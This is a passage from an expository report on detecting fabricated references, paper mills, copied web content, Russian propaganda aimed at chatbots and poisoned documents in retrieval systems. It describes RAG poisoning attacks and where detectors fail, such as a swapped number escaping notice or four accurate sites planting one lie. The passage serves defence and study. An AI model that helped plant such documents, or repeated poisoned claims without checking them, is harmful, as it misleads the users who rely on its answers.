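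In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Another 11 papers, all in a single journal and centred on the same two authors, contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern consistent with a paper mill.

In a commentary on the audit, former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argued for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only when such references are central to its conclusions. That rule suits an evidence pool better. A claim that rests on a nonexistent study has lost its support, whoever is to blame, but the paper's own measurements may still be sound.

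### Gene sequences and cell lines

To study a gene, researchers often switch it off with a short piece of RNA whose letters match it, and compare the result with that of a control sequence that should match no human gene. Nobody can tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, so checking it requires a search of the human genome. A program called Seek & Blastn extracts the sequences from a paper, runs that search, and flags any whose match contradicts the paper's description.

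The idea came from 48 strikingly similar papers about switching off genes. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* reports that some of their results were impossible, because the same sequence had served as both the treatment and the control but given different results. Journals later retracted 14 of the 48.

In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) ran the program on more than 11,700 papers. It flagged 3,423, and manual checks confirmed errors in 712 (21%) of them. If it missed no faulty papers, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones.

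A wrong sequence can invalidate an experiment, but it doesn't prove fraud. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* (Pathmendra, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists innocent causes such as copying errors and reuse of a faulty sequence from an earlier paper. It reports at least one wrong sequence in 91 of 334 checkable papers (27%) from the prestigious journal *Molecular Cancer*. Those papers had a median of 13 sequences. If honest authors had an independent 1 in 50 chance of getting each sequence wrong, 23% of papers with 13 sequences would contain an error.

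Errors repeated across papers are more informative than isolated ones. In one group of 75 faulty papers, 31 used the same control sequence or a close variant. The sequence was supposed to be inactive, but it matches a human gene. Researchers may have copied it innocently, but the shared mistake is evidence that the papers are not independent of each other.

A program can also check cell lines against public registers, to see whether a named line exists and comes from the tissue the paper describes. These registers list known lines and record which ones were misidentified, such as a supposed liver line that consists of cervical cancer cells. But only DNA testing can show which cells a laboratory used.

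These checks need the full paper. Most *Molecular Cancer* papers gave their sequences in supplementary files, which Seek & Blastn couldn't screen, so Pathmendra and colleagues checked those sequences by hand.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases and found that they widely disagree about which of the papers they cover have been retracted. Retraction lists should be the easiest record to use, since a program only has to look up each paper, but the result can depend on which database it checks.

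Asking a language model whether a paper has been retracted is a poor substitute for looking it up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models identified only 12–18% as retracted, and often gave the wrong reason. They rarely labelled sound papers as retracted, doing so in 28 of about 48,800 answers.

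Web access helps AI tools handle retracted papers, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a paper's topic, each tool presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

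In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek about the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, but invented references in 82. Newer systems may do better, though even a very capable model can't report a retraction that is missing from everything it can read.

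Retraction notices are often missing from AI training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. About 12,200 were there, and in a checked sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did the checking. The matching method fell short of Gracia's own standard in its first test, but in a second test on 150 new cases, 97% of the matches were right.

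A retrieval system can also have a retraction notice but leave it out of its answer. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tested academic search tools on a paper whose retraction had attracted little attention. AI2 Scholar QA, which had caught a famous retraction in an earlier test, summarised this paper without a warning. Undermind had missed the famous retraction but caught this one, apparently because its copy of the paper's title included the word "RETRACTED". Some tools labelled a paper as retracted in their search results but omitted the label from the written answer.

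Clear labels in the prompt can help models identify which version of a text is current. Gracia showed five models original and corrected passages of European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When each passage was dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. An operator should therefore check documents against a retraction database and either exclude retracted papers or include the retraction notice in every chunk.

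As with tortured phrases, most papers with fabricated references remain unretracted. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them when Topaz's team did its audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Retraction also doesn't prove fraud. Among the retracted papers Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%.

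### Records that a forger can't create afterwards

A forger can easily have a program look up every reference before publication, copy correct gene sequences from earlier studies and avoid retracted sources. These checks therefore catch careless authors and careless forgers. They also don't show whether a real source supports the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims of this kind a more common problem and harder to detect.

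A forger may even be able to create the record. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that don't seem to exist. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently. A forger could therefore make an invented study look real by citing it in several documents. An operator should require a record from the publisher or a library index, although a forger can also get one by posting the invented study as a preprint.

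Trial registration is harder to fake because public registries date each entry, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. A forger who invents a finished trial today can't backdate its entry. A forger can register a fake trial in advance, but the entry commits them to a location, a number of patients and a main outcome, and an investigator can ask the named hospital about it.

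Gracia registered each step of the study by recording a hash of the plan in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves only that the file existed by a certain time. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust Gracia's logs for the order of events. A timestamp also can't show that someone filed just one plan, so a forger could file 20 and reveal the one that fits the results.

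If a forger deposits raw data, others can run the patient-level checks that Carlisle used, although language models have made convincing datasets easier to invent. Data that a third party holds, such as a hospital's own records, are harder to fake because the forger would need that party's help or access to its systems.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of an AI evidence pool has a prior registration or deposited data behind it. The share is probably close to zero for ordinary web pages, since news reports, product reviews and forum posts have no such system. Even scientific collections can lose the details needed for a check. Only 3 of the 3,001 papers that Gracia examined in peS2o still had a reference list, so nobody could run a citation check on that collection without going back to the original papers. A missing record is therefore little reason to doubt most documents, but it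 is a warning sign for a recent clinical trial. A medical system could refuse to rely on such a trial until someone finds its registration.

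## Networks of authors, journals and websites that act together

A single careful forgery may contain no trace of fraud, but a business that makes thousands tends to reuse editors, pictures, templates and journals, often within a few months. This reuse is visible only when someone compares many documents, so a program that scores one abstract at a time, such as the classifier trained on retracted cancer papers, can't detect it. The tester has to check whether the documents have more in common than chance or ordinary collaboration would explain.

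### Editors, images and journals

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for such traces in several collections of papers. One was PLOS ONE, a journal that names the editor who accepted each article. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006, accepted by 18,329 editors, and had retracted 702 of those articles.

Their test checks whether an editor accepted more later-retracted articles than chance would explain. About 0.25% of the journal's articles are retracted, so an editor who accepts 100 articles has about a 0.2% chance of accepting three or more that are later retracted. But if all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 articles each, about 40 would reach three by chance. The team therefore used a correction that keeps false alarms to about 5% of the editors flagged. They also allowed for changes in the retraction rate from year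 to year.

The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for articles with comments on PubPeer. The team also counted editors who had sent their own papers to flagged colleagues unusually often, which brought the total to 45, or 0.25% of all editors. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. One group, spread over four countries, sent most of its submissions to its own members between 2020 and 2023.

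The journal had retracted more than half of the articles that this group accepted. The retraction notices were nearly identical and described a "series of submissions", so the journal had evidently already investigated the articles together. The test therefore partly repeated the journal's own findings, and it might not have exposed the group any earlier.

An editor's name is also weak evidence about a single paper. The percentages imply that the journal retracted about 212 of the roughly 3,600 articles that the 45 editors accepted, or 6%, compared with about 0.18% of articles accepted by other editors. A paper from a flagged editor was thus over 30 times as likely to be retracted, but 94% of these papers have not been retracted.

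A reused image is stronger evidence, because if two papers report different experiments but show the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong. Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports to link 2,213 papers through 4,188 cases of shared images. The papers fell into 20 clusters, the largest with 622 papers. Within the clusters, closely linked papers had mostly appeared in the same few years and with the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill illustrates a batch of papers from one bank of images and places them together. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers. The figures exclude clusters with fewer than 30 papers.

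A shared image can lead a checker from one bad paper to others. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports on a review of treatments for a type of brain haemorrhage. The reviewers found 243 problematic articles among 608, and they then used the images to find 36 more that the review had not included. A shared image doesn't show which paper is at fault, however, because a mill may have taken the picture from a genuine study.

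Author lists can also provide evidence of fraud, because a mill that sells places on a paper creates teams of people who have no other reason to work together. Richardson and colleagues studied a broker called ARDA, which guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. In five of those journals, 10.1% of the papers had authors from more than one country, which is consistent with selling places to strangers. Other mills recruit locally and produce papers with no foreign co-authors, so neither pattern is a reliable sign of fraud.

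Article topics were a clearer warning sign. In the five journals, between 34% and 99% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject. One HIV care journal on ARDA's list had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. A language model could compare every article in a corpus with its journal's stated subject at little expense.

A list of bad journals soon goes out of date. Scopus, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with only 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and replaced them with new ones.

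Richardson and colleagues also estimated growth from 32,786 papers that experts had linked to paper mills. The yearly number of such papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all papers. At those rates, mill papers would increase about a hundredfold in a decade, while the whole literature would grow by about 60%. The true growth may be slower because more people now search for mill papers, and the team acknowledges that some of the fraud may be old and only recently detected.

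### Advertisements and forecasts

Mills also leave traces in their marketing. In *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses in seven countries, with 51,812 dated prices. The median price was $788 for first authorship of an article and $420 for fifth. Prices for first authorship ranged from $57 to $5,631.

A paper mill's advertisement may not identify the finished paper, even when it gives a title and a target journal. Mills change the text before publication to protect their clients, and the article often appears in a different journal. A match may also point to an honest author, because mills often model the titles they advertise on published articles or copy them outright.

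After one paper mill noticed that researchers were monitoring its website, it added 17,763 fake sales contracts with titles based on real publications, more than twice the number of its genuine contracts (7,907). The researchers could separate them only because the fakes had a price of zero and no working purchase button, which the mill could easily have fixed. Anyone who builds a detector from forgers' own materials risks including decoys like these.

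A sudden burst of papers can reveal mass production even when nobody knows who is responsible. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) counted the papers that mentioned each of 36 health datasets. It used a standard forecasting method to predict later counts from those for 2014–2022, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history to forecast. Of the other 31, nine exceeded the upper limit of the forecast's 95% interval in 2025. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about one would be expected to do so by chance, although nine yearly counts are little data for a forecast.

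Journals published 23,005 papers on the nine datasets in 2025, 11,577 more than predicted. The GRADE Working Group's figure of roughly half comes from these numbers. Many titles also became more alike. Among papers on CDC WONDER, an American database that includes death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The case against papers on UK Biobank, a large British health study, is weaker. No word's share of their titles rose by more than 4 percentage points, and the study had released new data that honest researchers would want to analyse.

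The forecast gives the number of excess papers but can't identify them. If every excess paper were worthless and every expected one sound, a paper picked at random from the nine datasets would have a 50% chance of being bad. The real chance could be lower, because some of the growth has legitimate causes, or higher, because paper mills may also have written some of the expected papers.

Tests of individual papers may not identify the bad ones either. Spick and colleagues note that these papers seldom contain tortured phrases. Many also analyse real data, so their averages would be arithmetically possible. Their main fault is that somebody tried many combinations of variables and published whatever reached significance.

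### Copied mistakes

Websites have no handling editors, but groups of them can share owners, hosting accounts, page templates and publication times. An operator could look for these shared features by analogy with the journal studies. Another method, from research on combining databases, needs only the sites' content. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) describes how false information spreads from one source to another, with examples such as a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

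Suppose two websites list the employers of the same researchers. Where both are right, they agree whether or not one copied the other. Where both give the same wrong employer, copying is a much better explanation, because there are many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a formula. Let ε be the chance that a source gets a fact wrong when it does its own research, m the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copied any given fact. With ε = 0.2, m = 10 and c = 0.8, the probabilities are:

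| For one fact, the two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | ε²/m = 0.004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/m = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

A shared error is therefore about 40 times as likely under copying as under independence, while a shared truth is only 1.2 times as likely. These ratios multiply across facts. If a tester initially puts the probability of copying at 20%, ten shared truths raise it to 61%. If one of the ten is a shared error instead, the probability rises to 98%, and if one is a disagreement, it ends at 21%.

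The ratio of 40 depends on there being many wrong answers. If a popular misconception is the only wrong answer given, m is 1 and the ratio falls to about 4. A fair test should therefore give much less weight to common mistakes.

The tester must also know which answers are wrong, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues identify the wrong answers and the copiers together. Their program takes a majority vote, uses the result to estimate which sources copy, reduces the weight of the copiers' votes and recounts. It repeats the last three steps until the answers stop changing. With c = 0.8, a source that copied from one other source keeps a fifth of a vote, because its answer may still be independent.

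They tried the program on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, often wrongly. On 100 books whose covers they had checked, majority voting gave the right authors for 71. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89. The program identified 508 pairs of bookstores as probably dependent, but the team checked only the author lists, not whether the stores had copied, so this trial gives no false positive rate for copy detection.

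*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the principle fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. The copied facts are mostly true, but a system would still overestimate how many sources had confirmed them.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the copiers win the first vote. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, the independent sources were wrong so often that they rarely agreed with one another, so the copied answers won. This made the copiers look accurate, and each later round of voting gave them more weight. The same could happen on a subject that only one network of websites covers. The program would accept the network's claims as true because there were no others, and agreement on claims accepted as true is only weak evidence of copying. An operator could reduce this risk by measuring copying between the sites on well-covered subjects,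 where the errors are known, and applying the result to obscure ones.

### How much fifty documents are worth

A standard formula in statistics converts documents that depend on one another into an equivalent number of independent ones. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors of every two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of its original size. The effective number of sources is therefore

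n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Once documents share a common origin, collecting more of them adds very little. Fifty documents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 50/25.5, or about two independent documents. A thousand also count as about two, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty documents count as 8.5 and a thousand as just under ten.

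The formula describes a plain average that weights every document equally. Suppose 45 of 50 documents copy one report and the other five are independent. The plain average is equivalent to only about 1.2 independent sources because the copies dominate it. If the operator finds the copies and keeps one, six independent sources remain. Identifying the groups is therefore much better than applying a general discount for dependence. The formula assumes numerical estimates with equally correlated errors, so it is only a rough guide for claims in ordinary text.

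### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large real example of source dependence, consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish around 3.6 million articles a year. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites. DW reports that some of them have about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million visits to the state broadcaster RT. Analysts therefore suspect that the network is really aimed at search engines and language models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

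In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this picture in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had grouped claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. Their own test put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

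All 34 citations came from ten narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds whatever else exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

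Their 416 answers provide less evidence than 416 independent observations would. Three of the four chatbots changed their verdict on the claim only 3–4% of the time when asked again, so most repeats added almost no information. The study has closer to 52 observations, one for each pairing of question and chatbot, and having only 13 questions limits the evidence further.

The two explanations also overlap. A network that invents a story creates the void around it, since nobody else has written about an event that didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their results are good evidence that Pravda had not spread widely through the chatbots' answers, but they don't show that the network is harmless on subjects that no other source covers.

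The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The test used claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, while Mistral did so for 20%. Overall, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

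InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos that analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported the claims of a Russian outlet under European Union sanctions, and 52% directly refuted them. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Reporters Without Borders also found chatbots using sanctioned state-run outlets.

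These figures don't form a trend. The 2026 studies include Russian outlets outside the Pravda network, and GDI chose its questions from data voids, so its rates should be far higher than those for ordinary questions. The figures do show that newer models can still repeat state claims when a search finds little else.

GDI's example concerns Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not captured. Mistral said in one answer that Russia had taken it. Claude reported the Russian claim and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry. A caveat like Claude's is the most useful thing a test of source dependence can contribute in a data void. The test can show the user that five articles amount to one unconfirmed statement, though it can't supply the missing evidence.

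AI systems can keep repeating false claims even when known propaganda sites are blocked. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The answers still agreed with the false claim about as often (10 and 13 times out of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. A likely reason is that the same claims were available on other pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites. Once a claim is in an encyclopedia, a list of propaganda sites no longer catches it, but a program that traces each claim to its origin still could.

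InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans to manipulate AI included reference sites that look like Wikipedia, and about 200,000 web pages for Germany with hundreds of edits a month. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias went online before the hosting company blocked them.

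### Rewrites that replace their sources

Source diversity can fall even when no one is spreading propaganda. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulated content farms, which produce articles cheaply to attract search traffic. It started with 1,000 questions and ten real web pages for each. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 new articles per question by combining random selections of those pages. The researchers added the articles one at a time and recorded which documents ranked in the top ten.

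| Share of AI articles in the pool | Share in top ten, keyword search | Answers correct | Share in top ten, AI ranking | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 69% | 45% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 68% | 80% | 70% |

The AI articles were overrepresented in the top ranks, yet the answers stayed about as accurate, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the change. Accuracy held steady partly because a stronger model judged 67% of the AI articles correct, compared with 52% of the real pages.

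Yu and colleagues call this a collapse of source diversity, though they measured the share of AI articles, not the number of independent origins. That number must have fallen in one sense, because every article blended the same ten pages. If several articles repeat an error from one page, a system that counts documents will treat the error as well supported. A test that looks for copies of a single original would probably miss many of these articles, because each one mixes several sources.

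The team also tested articles with deliberately altered facts. When these were 67% of the pool, they made up 19% of the top ten results under keyword search and almost none under AI ranking. This offers limited reassurance, because the altered articles began as generic clickbait and a serious forger would write pages as well made as the blended ones.

### Honest groups that look like networks

Many of the patterns these tests detect have innocent causes. Newspapers print the same wire story, including its mistakes. A conference sends many papers to a few editors in the same month. Members of a large medical consortium publish dozens of papers together, with long lists of authors from many countries and the same description of their methods.

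Richardson and colleagues met one such problem when they also tested for editors who accepted unusually many papers within 30 days, since speed can be a sign of a mill. They flagged 88 at PLOS ONE, but one member of the team, a former editor there, knew that the journal had once encouraged its editors to work quickly. Only seven authors sent their papers to these fast editors unusually often, so speed was a poorer sign of collusion than retractions were.

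Retraction rates also vary by field. Richardson and colleagues found a rate of about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and a peak of about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer. An honest editor who handles only papers on microRNAs and cancer will therefore accumulate retractions. The team had enough data to check for this effect only in cell biology, where their conclusions held.

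These false alarms do little harm if the operator uses the result only to count sources, because 40 copies of a true wire story are no more informative than one. The operator should therefore keep all the members of a group, count the group as one source, and send it to a human reviewer only if it has other warning signs.

### The cost of looking independent

Forgers can easily vary their wording, but Dong and colleagues' method ignores wording, so forgers have to vary the facts as well. The team simulated this by starting with 25 sources, only five of them independent, and adding forged ones until the program accepted a false answer.

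| How the forged sources behave on other facts | False answers to plant | Forged sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything from one forged source | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| Often wrong, copy 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| Often wrong, copy 50% | 1 | 6 |
| Often wrong, copy 50% | 50 | Up to 100 |
| Copy 80% from a source that is always right | 1 | 4 |
| Copy 80% from a source that is always right | 5 | More than 700 |

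A forger who runs crude copies fails, but one who wants to change a single important answer can plant the lie on four sites that are accurate on nearly everything else. The program rates the sites as reliable because of their record, and one shared error is not enough to outweigh it. Old accounts and established websites are therefore valuable, because they come with a record that the forger would otherwise have to build. A language model could probably fill new sites with accurate pages at little cost, but the sites would still be new. *BuyTheBy* covers only academic products, so its prices don't show what an aged account costs.

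In science, a forger may make money by using real identities, because researchers pay to be listed as authors. At the median prices in the dataset, the first five places on an article bring in about $3,000. The buyers are real researchers with real employers, so their names would pass any check that the authors exist and work at different institutions. An investigation cited in the paper describing the dataset found that a mill had offered an editor $3,000 for each paper accepted.

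If an operator requires several named authors or several long-established websites, a well-funded forger can therefore buy them. It is harder to buy separate observations that other people can check, such as a second laboratory's measurements or a reporter's interview with a witness whom others can contact. A system that counts these observations will often find only one behind a long list of documents, and it should then present the answer as one source's claim.

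## Detectors built for retrieval systems

Meta-scientists developed their tests on published studies. Security researchers instead plant documents in a retrieval corpus and count how many a detector finds, so they measure error rates on working retrieval systems. Their usual test comes from PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack that planted five passages per question. The defence *GuardRAG* (October 2026) still uses this set-up.

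### Five kinds of defence

Most published defences are of five kinds, and each has a rough counterpart in meta-science. The reasoning is similar, although the formulas differ.

| Defence | What it looks for | Nearest meta-science test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier score | A passage whose wording or vector is unusual | Screening for tortured phrases or mill style |
| Clustering | Passages that resemble one another too closely | Duplicate detection; Carlisle's test for groups that are too alike |
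| Contradiction check | Documents that disagree | Cochran's Q, which measures disagreement between studies |
| Voting | The answer most documents give when the model reads each one alone | Counting positive and negative studies |
| Tracing | The passages behind an answer that someone has reported as wrong | Repeating an analysis with each study left out |

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these defences with its own tracing method, RAGOrigin. The next table shows how each performed against PoisonedRAG's passages in a database of 2.7 million texts. Each defence checked only a shortlist of texts close to the question.

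| Defence | Planted texts caught | Sound texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier score: perplexity | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier score: length of the text's vector | 40% | 9% |
| Clustering | 99% | 48% |
| Voting, adapted to flag single texts | 94% | 40% |
| Tracing by asking a language model (RAGForensics) | 100% | 5% |
| Tracing by RAGOrigin | 100% | 1% |

High perplexity can expose garbled passages but not fluent ones. The threshold was also very strict, since a text had to score higher than all of 1,000 sound texts. The clustering method flagged nearly half the sound texts, probably because it always splits the shortlist into two groups and flags one of them.

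Voting fails once the forger controls more than half of the retrieved texts, and PoisonedRAG's five passages often fill all five retrieval slots. Copies of the same text also count as separate votes unless the operator allows only one vote per origin.

Contradiction checks use a model that judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested a version that keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. It missed 79–100% of the planted documents, depending on the corpus, and removed 19–53% of the sound ones. A likely reason is that the planted documents agreed with one another and so formed the largest set. Dong and colleagues' program failed in the same way when copied answers won the first vote.

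### Tracing a reported error

RAGOrigin starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and asks a language model to answer from the top five texts, then from the next five, and so on. It stops when half of these batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then gives each text in the batches three scores:

- how similar the text is to the question
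- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how well the model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text

The program puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. It flags the high-scoring group as planted.

Across nine published attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most about 3% of legitimate texts and missed under 1% of planted ones. With the flagged texts deleted, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

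These results depend on the shortlist, which can contain a high share of planted texts. For example, if five planted texts fill the first batch and the second batch gives a different answer, the search stops at ten texts, half of them planted. The perplexity filter flagged almost nothing but still classified 57% of the texts correctly, so about 43% must have been planted. On another set of questions, the share was 23%. RAGOrigin would flag about 27,000 sound texts if its 1% false positive rate held across the whole database.

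RAGOrigin also flags some texts when nobody has planted any, because it always divides texts into two groups. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first ask the model the same question without documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check recognised 97% of the errors they collected that weren't caused by planted texts. It can't rule out planting when the error comes from a genuine but outdated document, however, since the model might not make that mistake without reading it. Someone could also report correct answers as wrong to get sound documents deleted, so the team recommends a human check.

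Tracing errors more precisely requires further assumptions. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an error to particular characters, but mostly assumes that the fault lies in one or a few continuous stretches of text. It acknowledges that real poisoning may be spread over several passages or depend on how planted and honest text interact. The truthful posts that Hu and colleagues selected to suggest a false rumour are an extreme case, because no single post is at fault.

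### When agreement looks suspicious

TRACE needs no report from a user. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it to find words that push a model toward the same answer in several documents. For each word or word fragment i in a document, it calculates

influence(i) = ‖∇ log P(y | document)‖

Here y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", P is the probability that the model writes it next, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the vector that represents word i. A large value means that a small change to that vector would strongly affect how likely the model is to start answering.

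TRACE takes the five most influential words in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps any phrase that appears in at least four of the five retrieved documents. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of y and raises an alarm if the same words are influential in at least three documents.

With these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of questions when all five documents were planted, 23% when three were, 10% when one was, and 13% when none were. It was therefore no more likely to flag a question with one planted document than a question with none. Looser settings caught 68% of the single planted documents, but loosening the settings can only add false alarms.

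The false positive rate also rose with the number of documents the system retrieved, to 58% with ten and 85% with twenty, because words are more likely to recur across a larger set of documents.

Genuine documents often agree because they are correct. In about 40% of TRACE's false alarms, the suspicious phrase matched the correct answer. On 17 questions where at least three sound passages supported the correct answer, the false positive rate was 39%. A system that discarded every flagged set would therefore lose some of its best-supported answers. Chen and colleagues so describe TRACE as a first screening step, not a general detector of poisoning.

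### An agent that combines several signals

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an evaluation agent that checks both the retrieved documents and the answer. Its poison detector combines five signals:

- phrases that try to override the model's instructions
- odd formatting, such as too many capitals
- contradictions between the two halves of a document
- contradictions between documents
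- vectors far from those of the other retrieved documents

The agent then calculates a trust score:

T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. The agent flags an answer if T is below 0.5. Since P can lower T by at most 0.25, a badly poisoned answer could still pass, so the agent also multiplies T by a penalty when P exceeds 0.70. For example, if an answer has T = 0.59 and P = 0.9, the penalty lowers T to 0.43 and the agent flags the answer.

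The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each run had 85 clean samples and 15 in which the team had altered the source document.

| Alteration | Caught |
|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| Swapped name or number | 0% |
| Mixture of all four | 40% |

In the mixed run, the agent flagged none of the 85 clean samples. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for a system that treated every sample as clean. These figures rest on only 15 altered documents per run. The team counted a miss even when the search hadn't retrieved the altered document, so the agent may never have seen some of the documents it was counted as missing.

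The agent did worse in other settings. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its accuracy was 73%, below the 85% that trusting everything would achieve. When Qwen 3.5 wrote the answers instead of Llama 3.3, the agent wrongly flagged 21–23 of the 85 clean samples because Qwen's hedged wording lowered F. A threshold that works for one model can therefore fail for another even when the documents are the same.

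### A changed value in normal text

The 0% in the table comes from a limit shared by every detector that relies on a text's surface features. A document with a swapped name or number has the same style and layout as the original. The agent gave such documents an average poison probability of about 0.32, far below the 0.70 that triggers the penalty, while documents with added instructions averaged 0.99. Giri and colleagues conclude that no change to the threshold or weights would fix this, and that the agent needs outside knowledge.

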